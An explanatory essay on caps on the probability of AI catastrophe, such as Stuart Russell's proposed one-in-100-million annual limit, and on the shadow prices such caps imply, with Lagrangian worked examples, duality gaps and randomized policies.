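# Shadow prices of catastrophe implied by probability caps on AI risk

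## Probability caps on AI catastrophe and the question of their price

A probability cap on AI risk is a rule that allows a course of AI development only if its chance of causing a catastrophe stays below a stated number (p*). Operations researchers call such a rule a chance constraint. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a very strict cap of one in 100 million to one in a billion a year on the chance that AI wipes out humanity. A cap like this does not specify what human survival is worth, but anyone who turns down something valuable because of it implicitly puts a value on avoiding the risk. Economists have a standard way of calculating that value, which they call a shadow price. Here it means the value people would gain per unit of extra catastrophe probability if the cap were slightly looser.

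### Russell's proposal

Russell gave this range in a newspaper interview at the end of 2025. According to Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell reasoned that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be ten to a hundred times smaller, presumably because extinction is so much worse. He added that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

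Russell also gave this number in pre-trial testimony on December 2, 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit claiming that Sam Altman deceived him about OpenAI becoming a for-profit company. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell as saying that the risk humanity would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". This time he compared AI with the background risk from asteroids. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell used both comparisons in a talk in Munich. He put the accepted chance of a meltdown at one in a million a year, ten times higher than in the interview, and kept extinction at one in 100 million.

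So the nuclear figure moves around and the extinction figure mostly doesn't. This suggests that Russell is not calculating one from the other. A calculation would need to say how much worse extinction is than a meltdown, and he gives no number for that in the interview. (Whether nuclear standards are a good guide for AI at all is a separate dispute.)

Russell would also make developers prove that they meet the cap before they deploy a system. He testified that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on extinction risk, partly because nobody understands how these systems work, so this is a heavy demand. Under his rule, a developer with no credible estimate could not deploy.

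### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a much looser number in February 2023. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. His examples included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers), the true quantum theory of gravity and an explanation of consciousness. He wrote that his own Faust parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

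The 0.02 was a tolerance for risk, though some readers took it as a forecast of doom. Aaronson separated the two in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but his forecast was about the same number. He gave a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely that the race would play a central part in saving humanity, and he favored going ahead with "extreme caution".

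Aaronson now has some of the answers he wanted. By late November 2026, Anthropic had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, as he mentions in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). He is also much more frightened than he was. In September, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) that the Singularity (the point where AI progress runs away from human control or understanding) seems to have already started, and that he wonders what sort of future his children can have. Somebody who accepted a 2% risk in 2023 in exchange for all of the answers might reasonably accept only a smaller risk now, since fewer answers are left to gain.

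Unlike Russell's cap, a Faust parameter specifies what humanity would get in return for the risk. Aaronson would presumably accept less risk for a smaller benefit, whereas Russell's limit stays at one in 100 million however large or small the benefits of AI. Oddly, Russell does consider benefits when he discusses nuclear power. In Koch's account of the argument, people accept the risk of a meltdown because the benefit of nuclear power is clear and the safeguards are quantifiable.

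Aaronson also draws on nuclear power, but takes nearly the opposite lesson from it. He says the antinuclear activists of the 1970s and 80s tied the industry up in bureaucracy and drove up its costs, so societies burned more fossil fuels and worsened climate change. Cheap low-carbon electricity would be an example of a forgone benefit, which is anything people lose because a rule blocks or delays an option.

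### Annual risks and one-off risks

Aaronson's 0.02 is two million times larger than one in 100 million. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Russell's number is a risk per year and Aaronson's covers a whole bargain. If a risk of p recurs independently every year for T years, the chance that the catastrophe happens at some point is

1 − (1 − p)^T,

which is close to p × T as long as the result is small. One in 100 million a year therefore adds up to about one in a million over a century. Measured against that, Aaronson's tolerance is 20,000 times larger, which is still an enormous gap.

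Whether AI poses a one-off or an annual risk depends on how the danger arises. If a powerful new system either goes wrong within months of its launch or never does, the launch carries a one-off risk, and an annual cap matters in only one year. Russell, however, told Whitworth that building superintelligent AI is like putting the whole world on a plane that takes off and never lands, so the system has to keep working forever. If so, the risk recurs every year, and even a tiny annual risk builds up.

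People who forecast human extinction from AI often leave out the time period. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026), for example, describes leading researchers giving odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) does include a period when it reports the personal estimate of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, of a greater than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, which is a million times an annual risk of one in 100 million. Spread over a century, it is about 0.1% a year, or 100,000 times that risk.

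Those match the two multipliers from Russell's interview. He may have had a calculation like this in mind, though he didn't show his working. In Munich he used a multiplier of ten million, which equals one in ten divided by one in 100 million, with no adjustment for time.

### Which catastrophes count

Russell's cap covers extinction, while Aaronson's covers "existential catastrophe", which usually also includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, even if some people survive. In the Whitworth interview, Russell also describes catastrophes of mass death that fall well short of either, such as a small engineered pandemic, a war that AI triggers by influencing people's opinions, and cyberattacks that bring down global communications. He thinks each could kill thousands or millions of people and cost between several hundred billion dollars and trillions.

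Applying one number to all of these would be strange, and NDTV reports that Russell wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. The type of catastrophe also affects any price derived from a cap, because extinction kills everyone now alive and prevents all future generations, while a pandemic that kills a million people does neither.

Safety engineers make a related distinction between individual risk, the annual probability that a single person dies, and societal risk, which concerns the probability of an event that kills many people (*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, 2025). Caps on AI catastrophe are about societal risk. Two hazards can give each person the same chance of dying but pose very different societal risks if one kills people in separate incidents and the other kills either everyone at once or nobody.

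### Numerical caps in law and company policy

As of late 2026, no law or company policy appears to set a numerical cap on the chance of an AI catastrophe. Other dangerous industries do use numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites figures of one in a billion per flight-hour for aviation, and one in 10,000 and one in a million per plant per year for UK nuclear power.

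AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require a company to add safeguards if it finds that its model can do a specified thing. A common example is giving "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) accepts that this phrase describes a real danger but finds it too vague to enforce consistently because it includes no numbers. Even a precise threshold would not specify how likely an attack is once a model crosses it.

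The company policies mostly date from after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 16 developers signed safety commitments. The nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve of the resulting documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). One group of criteria requires a company to state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on that group, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores apply to the documents as they stood in 2025, and companies revise them, so some may be more exact by now.

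The laws that Stelling and colleagues discuss don't fill the gap, because they rely on the same documents, which the companies write themselves. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own.

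Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with no explicit risk tolerance still sets one implicitly, through the safeguards it pays for and the ones it skips. If that's right, such a company also puts some price on catastrophe, but outsiders would find that price much harder to work out than one implied by a published cap.

### Caps and expected value

The main alternative to a cap is the expected-value rule, under which you multiply the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities and choose the option with the highest total. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses this kind of reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* to explain why mathematicians might work on AI safety. He writes that if they could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

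The same arithmetic shows how strict Russell's cap is. With a little over eight billion people alive, a one-in-100-million annual chance of extinction means about 80 expected deaths a year worldwide. At one in a billion, it is about eight. These figures leave out everyone who would have been born later, and many people consider the loss of those future lives the worst part of extinction.

A small example shows how the two rules come apart. A company can choose a safe project that earns $30 million for certain, or a risky project with a 90% chance of earning $100 million and a 10% chance of losing $500 million. The expected value of the risky project is

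0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $500 million = $40 million,

so the expected-value rule favors it. Now suppose the company has a policy against any project with more than a 5% chance of the big loss. The policy rules out the risky project, and the company takes the $30 million. This cap is binding, which means that it rules out the option the company would otherwise have chosen. A cap of 20% would allow both projects and change nothing, so it would not be binding.

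The cap does not depend on the size of the loss. The 5% policy would rule out the risky project whether the loss were $50 million or $50 billion. The company needs only a probability to apply the cap, whereas the expected-value rule also requires a figure for the loss. This is a large part of the appeal of caps for a catastrophe like extinction, where people disagree wildly about what figure to use, or think it is wrong to use one at all.

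Governments already put a monetary value on small risks of death using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount of money people will give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay $100 each, on average, to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. The EPA's default VSL is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars.

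The VSL and the shadow price of a cap are both an amount of value divided by a change in probability. Economists estimate the VSL from what people do or say about small risks to themselves, such as what they pay for car safety features or smoke detectors. The EPA stresses that the VSL is not the amount anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. People make no similar everyday choices about the survival of humanity, but whoever sets a cap on extinction risk makes a choice that implies a price, quite possibly without having one in mind.

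If forecasts like Hubinger's are even roughly right, the risk from AI is far above Russell's cap. The cap would then stop AI development that many people expect to be worth a great deal, without anyone having put a value on human survival. How much would survival have to be worth for the expected-value rule to lead to the same decision?

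## How a binding cap becomes a price

For the company choosing between two projects, one line of arithmetic answers the question. Suppose the big loss were $600 million instead of $500 million. The expected value of the risky project would then be

0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $600 million = $30 million,

which is exactly what the safe project earns. So a company that follows the expected-value rule picks the safe project only if it treats the loss as worse than $600 million. The 5% policy works as if the company had added at least $100 million to the loss.

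With only two options, we can find only the minimum penalty that matches the cap, because adding $100 billion to the loss would also lead to the safe project. With a whole range of options, from very cautious to very bold, a cap usually corresponds to one exact penalty. Economists and engineers find it with a method that goes back to the 18th-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange.

### Swapping the cap for a penalty

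Let x stand for an option, such as how widely a company deploys an AI system. Let u(x) be the value of the outcome, which is uncertain, and E[u(x)] its expected value. P(x) is the chance of catastrophe if the company chooses x. The problem with a cap is then:

maximize E[u(x)], subject to P(x) ≤ p*.

Lagrange's method drops the cap and charges for risk instead. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a textbook appendix that teaches the method, combines the objective and the constraint into a single expression, the Lagrangian. For a probability cap, it is

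L = E[u(x)] − λ(P(x) − p*).

Here λ, which is zero or higher, is the charge per unit of probability. An option above the cap loses value in proportion to the excess, and an option below the cap gains value at the same rate.

The next step uses the fact that a probability is itself an expected value. Define an indicator, written 1(catastrophe), that equals 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is

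1 × P(x) + 0 × (1 − P(x)) = P(x).

Putting the indicator in place of P(x) gives

L = E[u(x)] − λE[1(catastrophe)] + λp*
= E[u(x) − λ·1(catastrophe)] + λp*.

The final term, λp*, is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which option is best. Dropping it leaves the expected-value rule, with the cap replaced by a penalty of λ on every outcome that contains a catastrophe.

### Why the penalty leads to the same choice

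Suppose someone finds a λ for which the best option under the penalty, x₁, has a chance of catastrophe of exactly p*. Then x₁ is also the best option under the cap. To see why, take any other option x that the cap allows. Since x₁ is the best option under the penalty,

E[u(x₁)] − λp* ≥ E[u(x)] − λP(x),

and moving a term across gives

E[u(x₁)] ≥ E[u(x)] + λ(p* − P(x)).

The cap allows x, so P(x) is at most p* and the last term is zero or positive. Therefore x₁ has at least as high an expected value as x or any other option the cap allows.

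*Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* proves a version of this for constraints that must hold exactly, and compares λ to a knob that you turn until the constraint holds. Raising λ can never lead to a riskier choice. If one option beats a riskier one at a low λ, raising λ lowers the riskier option's score by more, so the safer option still wins.

According to *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, multipliers work for any objective over any set of options, so the curves need not be smooth and the options need not even be numerical. The method may fail to find a solution, as happens when no single penalty matches a cap, but any solution it does find is correct, which is why the paper calls it "fail-safe."

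### When the price is zero

If the option with the highest expected value already satisfies the cap, no penalty is needed and λ is zero. λ was zero for the company with a 20% cap because that cap allowed both projects. In general, either λ is zero or the chosen option's risk equals the cap.

An algorithm in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), an engineering dissertation, uses this fact to steer a simulated robot. The robot has to reach a target while random noise pushes it off course, and a cap limits its chance of crashing into an obstacle or the outer boundary. The dissertation rewrites this chance as the expected value of an indicator, as above, so each crash adds a penalty of λ.

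The algorithm starts with a price of zero and finds the best way to steer. If the robot's chance of crashing is within the cap, the algorithm stops there. Otherwise it tries a positive price and estimates the chance of a crash from 100,000 simulated paths. It raises the price if that chance is above the cap and lowers it if the chance is below. It took three rounds on average to get close enough to the cap.

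At a price of 0.05, the best steering pushes the robot toward the obstacle or the boundary from most of the safe area, because the robot stops accumulating costs once it crashes and the price of crashing is low. At 0.13, the robot steers hard toward its target whenever it gets near the edge. According to the dissertation, the price should fall as the cap loosens, and the bumps in the computed curve come from numerical error.

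*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) uses the same kind of Lagrangian to train software agents by trial and error, with a cap on the chance that an agent's total costs reach a given level. Both works assume that at least one way of acting has a risk strictly below the cap, which rules out a cap of zero.

### The price as the value of a looser cap

The penalty λ that reproduces the capped choice also equals the shadow price, the rate at which people gain value as the cap loosens.

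Let V(p*) be the highest expected value available under a cap of p*. When the cap binds, the chosen option x₁ has a risk of exactly p*, so adding λ(p* − P(x₁)) adds zero:

V(p*) = E[u(x₁)] + λ(p* − P(x₁)).

Now loosen the cap slightly. The allowance p* grows, and x₁ and λ both adjust. The chain rule gives one term for each of these changes:

dV/dp* = λ + (dx₁/dp*) × d/dx[E[u(x)] − λP(x)] + (dλ/dp*) × (p* − P(x₁)).

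The term with dx₁/dp* vanishes because x₁ maximizes expected value minus the penalty, and the slope of a smooth curve is zero at its peak. The term with dλ/dp* vanishes because P(x₁) equals p*. That leaves

dV/dp* = λ.

This is a case of the envelope theorem. When you work out the effect of a small change in circumstances, you can ignore the readjustment of a choice that was already the best one, because that readjustment barely affects the result, just as one step from the top of a hill barely changes your height.

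λ is measured in value per unit of probability, where one unit is the difference between no chance of catastrophe and certain catastrophe. The rate makes sense even if the probability never changes by that much, just as a car can travel at 60 miles an hour for only five minutes. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is also a rate, so someone can have a VSL of $10 million without being able to pay anything close to that.

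### A worked example

Suppose a company deploys an AI system in a fraction x of the system's possible uses, starting with the most valuable. The benefit is 100√x, so each additional use adds less, and full deployment (x = 1) is worth 100. The chance of catastrophe is 0.1x, which reaches 10% at full deployment. For now, the objective includes the benefit but not the loss from catastrophe.

Without a cap, the company deploys fully. A cap of p* = 0.001 limits it to x = 0.01, which gives a benefit of 10. For any binding cap, x is 10p*, so

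V(p*) = 100√(10p*), and λ = dV/dp* = 50√10 / √p* ≈ 158 / √p*.

At p* = 0.001, the shadow price is 5,000, or 50 times the greatest possible benefit. At p* = 0.000001, it is about 158,000.

You can check the first figure by loosening the cap from 0.001 to 0.00101. The company can then deploy in 1.01% of uses, and its benefit rises from 10 to about 10.0499. Dividing the gain by the extra 0.00001 of probability gives roughly 4,990, and the result approaches 5,000 as the step gets smaller.

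To check that the penalty leads back to the same choice, drop the cap and maximize the benefit minus the expected penalty:

100√x − 5,000 × 0.1x.

The slope of this expression is 50/√x − 500, which is zero at x = 0.01. The table compares that choice with some others.

| Deployment (x) | Benefit | Chance of catastrophe | Expected penalty | Benefit minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 5 | 0.00025 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
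| 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 20 | 0.004 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 500 | −400 |

With a penalty of 158,000, the same calculation gives x = 0.00001, which is what the cap of one in a million allows.

A company that can never gain more than 100 acts as if a catastrophe costs 5,000. The penalty can be this much larger than the gain because the company incurs it only with a small probability, so the expected cost of deploying in 1% of uses is 5. A penalty of 100 would add an expected cost of 10 to full deployment, and the company would still deploy fully. Any penalty up to 500 leaves full deployment as the best choice.

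The shadow price also applies only to a small loosening of the cap. Going from x = 0.01 to full deployment gains 90 for an extra 0.099 of probability, or about 909 per unit. If those were the only two options, any penalty above 909 would make the company choose x = 0.01. The penalty must be the full 5,000 for the company to also reject every level in between, such as deploying in 2% of uses.

Tightening the cap to one in a million multiplies the shadow price by 32, but the average gain per unit of risk from that cap to full deployment is still only about 997. Most of the rise comes from the shape of the benefit curve, which is extremely steep near zero. If the benefit were 100x instead of 100√x, each unit of risk would bring the same benefit, and the shadow price would be 1,000 however tight the cap was. A very high shadow price for a very strict cap therefore depends heavily on a guess about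 how valuable the first few uses of AI are relative to their risk.

### Losses that the objective already counts

The example left the harm from catastrophe out of the objective, but most people would include some of it. If an analyst already counts the deaths in u, for instance by multiplying them by the VSL, the shadow price measures only the extra penalty that the cap adds. The total implied loss is then the shadow price plus the loss already counted in the objective.

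Suppose the objective counts a loss of D if the catastrophe happens. It becomes 100√x − D × P(x), and the Lagrangian is

L = 100√x − (D + λ)P(x) + λp*.

Only the sum of D and λ affects the choice. Under the cap of 0.001, that sum has to be 5,000 for the company to choose x = 0.01. If D is 2,000, the shadow price is therefore 3,000. If D is 5,000, the expected-value rule already leads to x = 0.01 without the cap, so the shadow price is zero.

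A company with a D of 8,000 would choose a risk of about 0.0004 without any cap. The cap doesn't bind, so the total implied loss stays at 8,000, and the cap gives no information about how bad the company thinks a catastrophe is.

Two people can therefore support the same cap, agree about the benefits and risks, and still get different shadow prices because one of them has already counted the deaths as a loss. As long as the cap binds for both, the total implied loss is the same, so the total is the better figure to compare with outside estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be. For the two projects, the policy implies an extra penalty of at least $100 million and a total loss of at least $600 million.

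The total can also be lower than the shadow price. A crash ends the running costs in the robot's objective, so part of the penalty only cancels out that saving.

### A utility function with a jump

Decision theorists arrived at the same penalty from a different starting point. Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, modeled people who have an aspiration level, a result that separates success from failure. These people care about the overall probabilities of success and failure as well as expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Diecidue and van de Ven showed that adding those probabilities to expected utility is equivalent to using expected utility with a discontinuous utility function, one that jumps.

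This is because the probability of failure is the expected value of its indicator, so subtracting λ times that probability from expected utility is the same as subtracting λ from the utility of each failure. A graph of utility against outcomes then has a sudden drop of λ at the aspiration level. If failure means catastrophe, expected utility minus this penalty is the same expression derived from the cap.

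*An aspirational perspective on the negative risk-return relationship* (Bakó and Neszveda, 2024) uses a jump like this to explain why risky stocks sometimes earn less than safe ones. In its model, an investor who falls short of the aspiration level suffers a fixed loss of utility, perhaps from regret or humiliation. The loss is the same whether the investor falls just short or far short.

A probability cap also applies the same penalty, λ, to every outcome that its definition of catastrophe covers. If the definition covers both an engineered pandemic that kills a million people and human extinction, any difference in how the two are valued has to come from u. Separate caps for separate types of catastrophe, which Russell favors, would give each type its own shadow price.

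A jump in someone's utility function doesn't make them irrational by the usual standards. Alaoui and Penta (2022) point out in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure* that the standard axioms of expected utility don't require the function to be continuous. But one of those axioms does rule out an infinite jump. Roughly, if you prefer A to B and B to C, you must still prefer A to B when A comes with a small enough chance of C. A huge but finite penalty for extinction is compatible with this axiom, but someone who would refuse any benefit, however large, to avoid the tiniest added chance of extinction violates it.

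It is less clear whether people have such jumps. In *No aspiration to win?*, Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven ran two lottery experiments designed to detect a jump at zero, where a gain turns into a loss, and found no support for one. The equivalence is algebraic, so it holds whether or not people have such jumps. But the result is a reason to doubt that a regulator could infer λ from people's everyday choices and apply it to catastrophes.

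### Fixing the penalty or fixing the cap

In Bakó and Neszveda's model, λ is a fixed feature of the investor's tastes, whereas under a cap, p* is fixed and λ depends on the available options. The two approaches can agree in one situation and disagree when it changes.

The table starts from the worked example, where a cap of 0.001 and a penalty of 5,000 lead to the same choice, and then varies the benefits and risks. As before, the objective includes no other loss from catastrophe.

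| Situation | Deployment under the cap | Risk under the cap | Shadow price of the cap | Deployment under the fixed penalty | Risk under the fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.01 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Benefits double | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Benefits halve | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2,500 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |
| Risk of each use halves | 0.02 | 0.001 | about 7,070 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

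When the benefits double, a company facing a fixed penalty accepts four times the risk. Under the cap, the company deploys as before and the shadow price doubles. A fixed penalty is therefore more like Aaronson's Faust parameter, which depends on what humanity gets in return, and the cap is like Russell's limit.

The cap is sometimes less strict than the fixed penalty. When the benefits halve, the penalty leads the company to cut its risk by three quarters, but the cap still allows the full 0.001, and would do so even if the benefits were fairly trivial.

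If engineers halve the risk of each use, the company with a fixed penalty deploys four times as widely, so its total risk doubles. The company is still better off by its own measure because its benefit also doubles. But a regulator concerned mainly with limiting total risk would be alarmed by this increase and could prevent it with a cap.

Operations researchers have argued about this kind of substitution for decades. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares chance constraints with models that include the cost of corrective action after things go wrong. It distinguishes mathematical equivalence from economic equivalence, and argues that moving from one type of model to the other loses much of the practical usefulness. It concludes that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". This criticism is weaker for extinction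 than for a recoverable loss such as a flooded warehouse, because nobody would be left to take corrective action.

Still, the difference would cause trouble for a regulator who wanted to replace a cap on AI risk with an equivalent fine or tax. The regulator would have to recalculate the amount whenever the benefits or risks of AI changed, and both change from month to month.

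## When no single price matches the cap

A regulator can recalculate the matching penalty only if one exists. One always existed in the worked example, because the company could deploy AI in any fraction of its uses and each extra use added less benefit than the one before. But many decisions about AI involve only a few options. A government might have no practical options besides banning a kind of system, licensing it or leaving it alone. In such cases, a cap can match a huge range of penalties, or none.

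### A range of prices

Suppose a regulator can halt an AI program or let it go ahead, either slowly or fast. Halting brings no benefit and no risk. Going slow brings a benefit of 60 and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and going fast brings a benefit of 100 and a 5% chance. The cap on the chance of catastrophe is 1%. As in the earlier example, the objective leaves out the loss from catastrophe.

The cap rules out going fast, so the regulator goes slow. A penalty of λ leads to the same choice if slow beats fast,

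60 − 0.001λ > 100 − 0.05λ, so λ > 40 / 0.049 ≈ 816,

and slow also beats halting,

60 − 0.001λ > 0, so λ < 60,000.

Every penalty between about 816 and 60,000 therefore matches the cap. The benefit the regulator turned down sets the lower end of this range, and the risk it accepted sets the upper end. The upper end is more than 70 times the lower, and we can't tell from the choice where in the range the regulator's view lies. If the objective already counted a loss of 500 for a catastrophe, both ends of the penalty range would fall by 500, but the total implied loss would still lie between about 816 and 60,000.

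The penalty also no longer equals the value of a looser cap. Raising the cap from 1% to 1.1% gains nothing, because no option has a risk in between. The benefit stays the same until the cap reaches 5%, when it jumps by 40. A penalty calculated from a small loosening would therefore be zero, but with a penalty of zero the regulator would go fast.

The exact number in the cap makes little difference, because any cap from 0.1% to just below 5% leads to the slow option and gives the same range of prices.

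*Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) uses a stricter test for whether a price exists. Under this test, a positive penalty counts as a price only if the chosen option uses up the whole cap. Going slow uses a tenth of the cap, so the cap has no price by this standard, even though thousands of penalties lead to the right choice.

### An option that no penalty selects

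Suppose the regulator also has a moderate option, with a benefit of 62 and a 0.8% chance of catastrophe. The regulator picks it because it satisfies the cap and has a benefit 2 higher than going slow. No single penalty on catastrophe can lead to the same choice, because the penalty would have to be below 2 / 0.007 ≈ 286 for moderate to beat slow and above 38 / 0.042 ≈ 905 for moderate to beat fast.

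The table gives each option's benefit minus its expected penalty at three levels of λ.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Benefit | Score at λ = 500 | Score at λ = 2,000 | Score at λ = 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 0.001 | 60 | 59.5 | 58 | −10 |
| Moderate | 0.008 | 62 | 58 | 46 | −498 |
| Fast | 0.05 | 100 | 75 | 0 | −3,400 |

As the penalty on risk rises, the best option goes from fast to slow to halt, skipping moderate. The step from slow to moderate gains about 286 per unit of extra risk, and the step from moderate to fast gains about 905. Any penalty low enough to justify the first step also justifies the second, so only a hard limit on risk makes someone stop at moderate.

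This can happen with a continuous range of options too. Suppose the benefit of deploying AI in a fraction x of its uses is 100x² instead of 100√x, perhaps because the systems are worth much more once most of the economy uses them. The chance of catastrophe is still 0.1x. A cap of 4% limits the company to x = 0.4, which gives a benefit of 16. The highest benefit under a cap of p* is 10,000p*², so loosening the cap slightly adds benefit at a rate of 20,000p* per unit of probability, or 800 at the 4% cap.

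Now drop the cap and charge a penalty of 800. The company maximizes

100x² − 80x,

which is −16 at x = 0.4, zero with no deployment and 20 with full deployment. So the company deploys fully and takes a 10% risk. The capped choice is actually the worst one available under this penalty. If the penalty is above 1,000, the company doesn't deploy at all, and no penalty leads it to stop partway.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same thing for a small problem built from a sine and a cosine, where every penalty pushes the solution to one end of the range or the other. They add that this failure is hard to check for in advance, because you would need to know the trade-off curve near the cap, which means solving the capped problem first.

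Ramirez and colleagues want engineers who train neural networks to state a limit instead of a penalty whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. Other people can check a stated limit. Lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement as surely as raising a limit does, but it can pass for routine tuning. This is also a decent argument for capping the probability of AI catastrophe, as long as somebody can measure it. But the chance of extinction is much harder to measure than the quantities Ramirez and colleagues want to limit, such as a model's memory use.

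### The duality gap

Mathematicians measure this kind of mismatch with the duality gap. For any penalty λ, each option's score is its benefit plus λ times the unused part of the cap, or minus λ times the excess over the cap. Every option within the cap scores at least its own benefit, so the highest score among all options is an upper bound on the best benefit the cap allows. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest such bound, over all penalties, and that best benefit.

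For the regulator with four options, the lowest estimate comes at a penalty of about 816.3, where slow and fast tie:

slow: 60 + 816.3 × 0.009 ≈ 67.35
fast: 100 − 816.3 × 0.04 ≈ 67.35.

The regulator really gets 62 from the moderate option, so the gap is about 5.35.

If the moderate option is removed again, the regulator gets 60 and the gap grows to about 7.35, even though a range of penalties led to the right choice in that case. A positive gap therefore proves that no penalty passes the stricter test from Brooks and Geoffrion, but some penalty may still reproduce the choice. A regulator who only wants to know whether some penalty could replace the cap can find out by comparing the options in pairs, as above.

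### Closing the gap with a lottery

The regulator can actually achieve the 67.35 by drawing lots. Suppose a draw gives an 81.6% chance of going slow and an 18.4% chance of going fast. The overall chance of catastrophe is

0.816 × 0.001 + 0.184 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01,

which just meets the cap, and the expected benefit is

0.816 × 60 + 0.184 × 100 ≈ 67.35.

Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016) prove in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* that the gain from the best lottery equals the duality gap. In their simplest example, a driver must keep the chance of failure at or below 1%. One path costs 20 and fails 0.5% of the time, and the other costs 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. Without a lottery, the driver has to take the first path. Choosing between the paths by coin flip lowers the average cost to 15 and gives a failure chance of exactly 1%.

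Lotteries also produce a single price. Brooks and Geoffrion let the decision maker choose a probability for each option, which turns the task into a linear program, a type of problem whose solution includes prices. For the regulator, the price is about 816, the rate at which benefit rises with risk between slow and fast. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) similarly concludes that, for systems that make a series of decisions over time, the gap disappears if they can randomize between plans and may remain otherwise.

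How much a lottery helps varies a lot. In one of the path-planning problems from Ono and colleagues, it cut the expected length of the path from 130.8 to 104.2. In a simulated Mars landing, it cut the distance a rover would have to drive by only about 0.1%. Across 200 problems with random obstacles, the lottery did better in 37, often by very little, and made no difference in the rest. *“Dice”-sion–Making Under Uncertainty* identifies conditions under which randomizing can't help. One is that any blend of two permitted decisions is also permitted and is no riskier than the average of the two, which isn't true of a short list of separate options.

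A lottery over catastrophe may not be acceptable, though. Brooks and Geoffrion leave that judgment to the user, but they think that if lotteries are "legitimate and acceptable", the problem should have included them from the start.

In the Mars example, the cap on the chance of a failed landing was 0.1%, and the best lottery was between a site with a 0.016% chance of failure and one with a 0.574% chance. Ono and colleagues point out that an agency with 1,000 landers could send 849 to the safer site and 151 to the other. With a single lander, whether the plan meets the cap depends on who knows the result of the draw. Anyone who has seen the draw pick the riskier site knows that the chance of failure is well above the cap.

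For extinction, humanity is in the same position as the single lander. In 18% of draws, the regulator would have to let the AI program go ahead with a known 5% chance of catastrophe, five times what the cap allows. The regulator would find it very hard to stick to that result, and the public would have good reason to object.

A defender of the lottery could answer that the catastrophe is a matter of chance anyway, and that a 1% risk is the same whatever the source of the randomness. That is consistent, but it has the strange implication that a project certain to kill everyone would satisfy a 1% cap if a draw gave it a 1% chance of going ahead. Someone who follows the expected-value rule would also have no need for a lottery, because the average of two scores is never higher than the better one. The lottery helps here only because the cap forbids going fast outright, so it looks more like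 a way around the cap than a remedy.

Another possible remedy is a penalty that keeps changing. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which no fixed weighting of an agent's rewards produces the behavior that the constraints require. In its solution, the agent observes the current multipliers, which are adjusted as it acts. This makes sense for requirements that an agent meets by accumulating rewards over many actions, but it suits a cap on extinction risk less well because extinction can happen only once.

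### One cap with several prices

The price that matches a cap depends on the available options, so it can't be worked out from the cap alone. Suppose the regulator who could only halt, go slow or go fast gains a brisk option, with a benefit of 90 and a 2% chance of catastrophe. The cap forbids it, so the regulator still goes slow. But the lowest matching penalty rises from 816 to 30 / 0.019 ≈ 1,579, because the brisk option offers more benefit per unit of added risk than the fast one.

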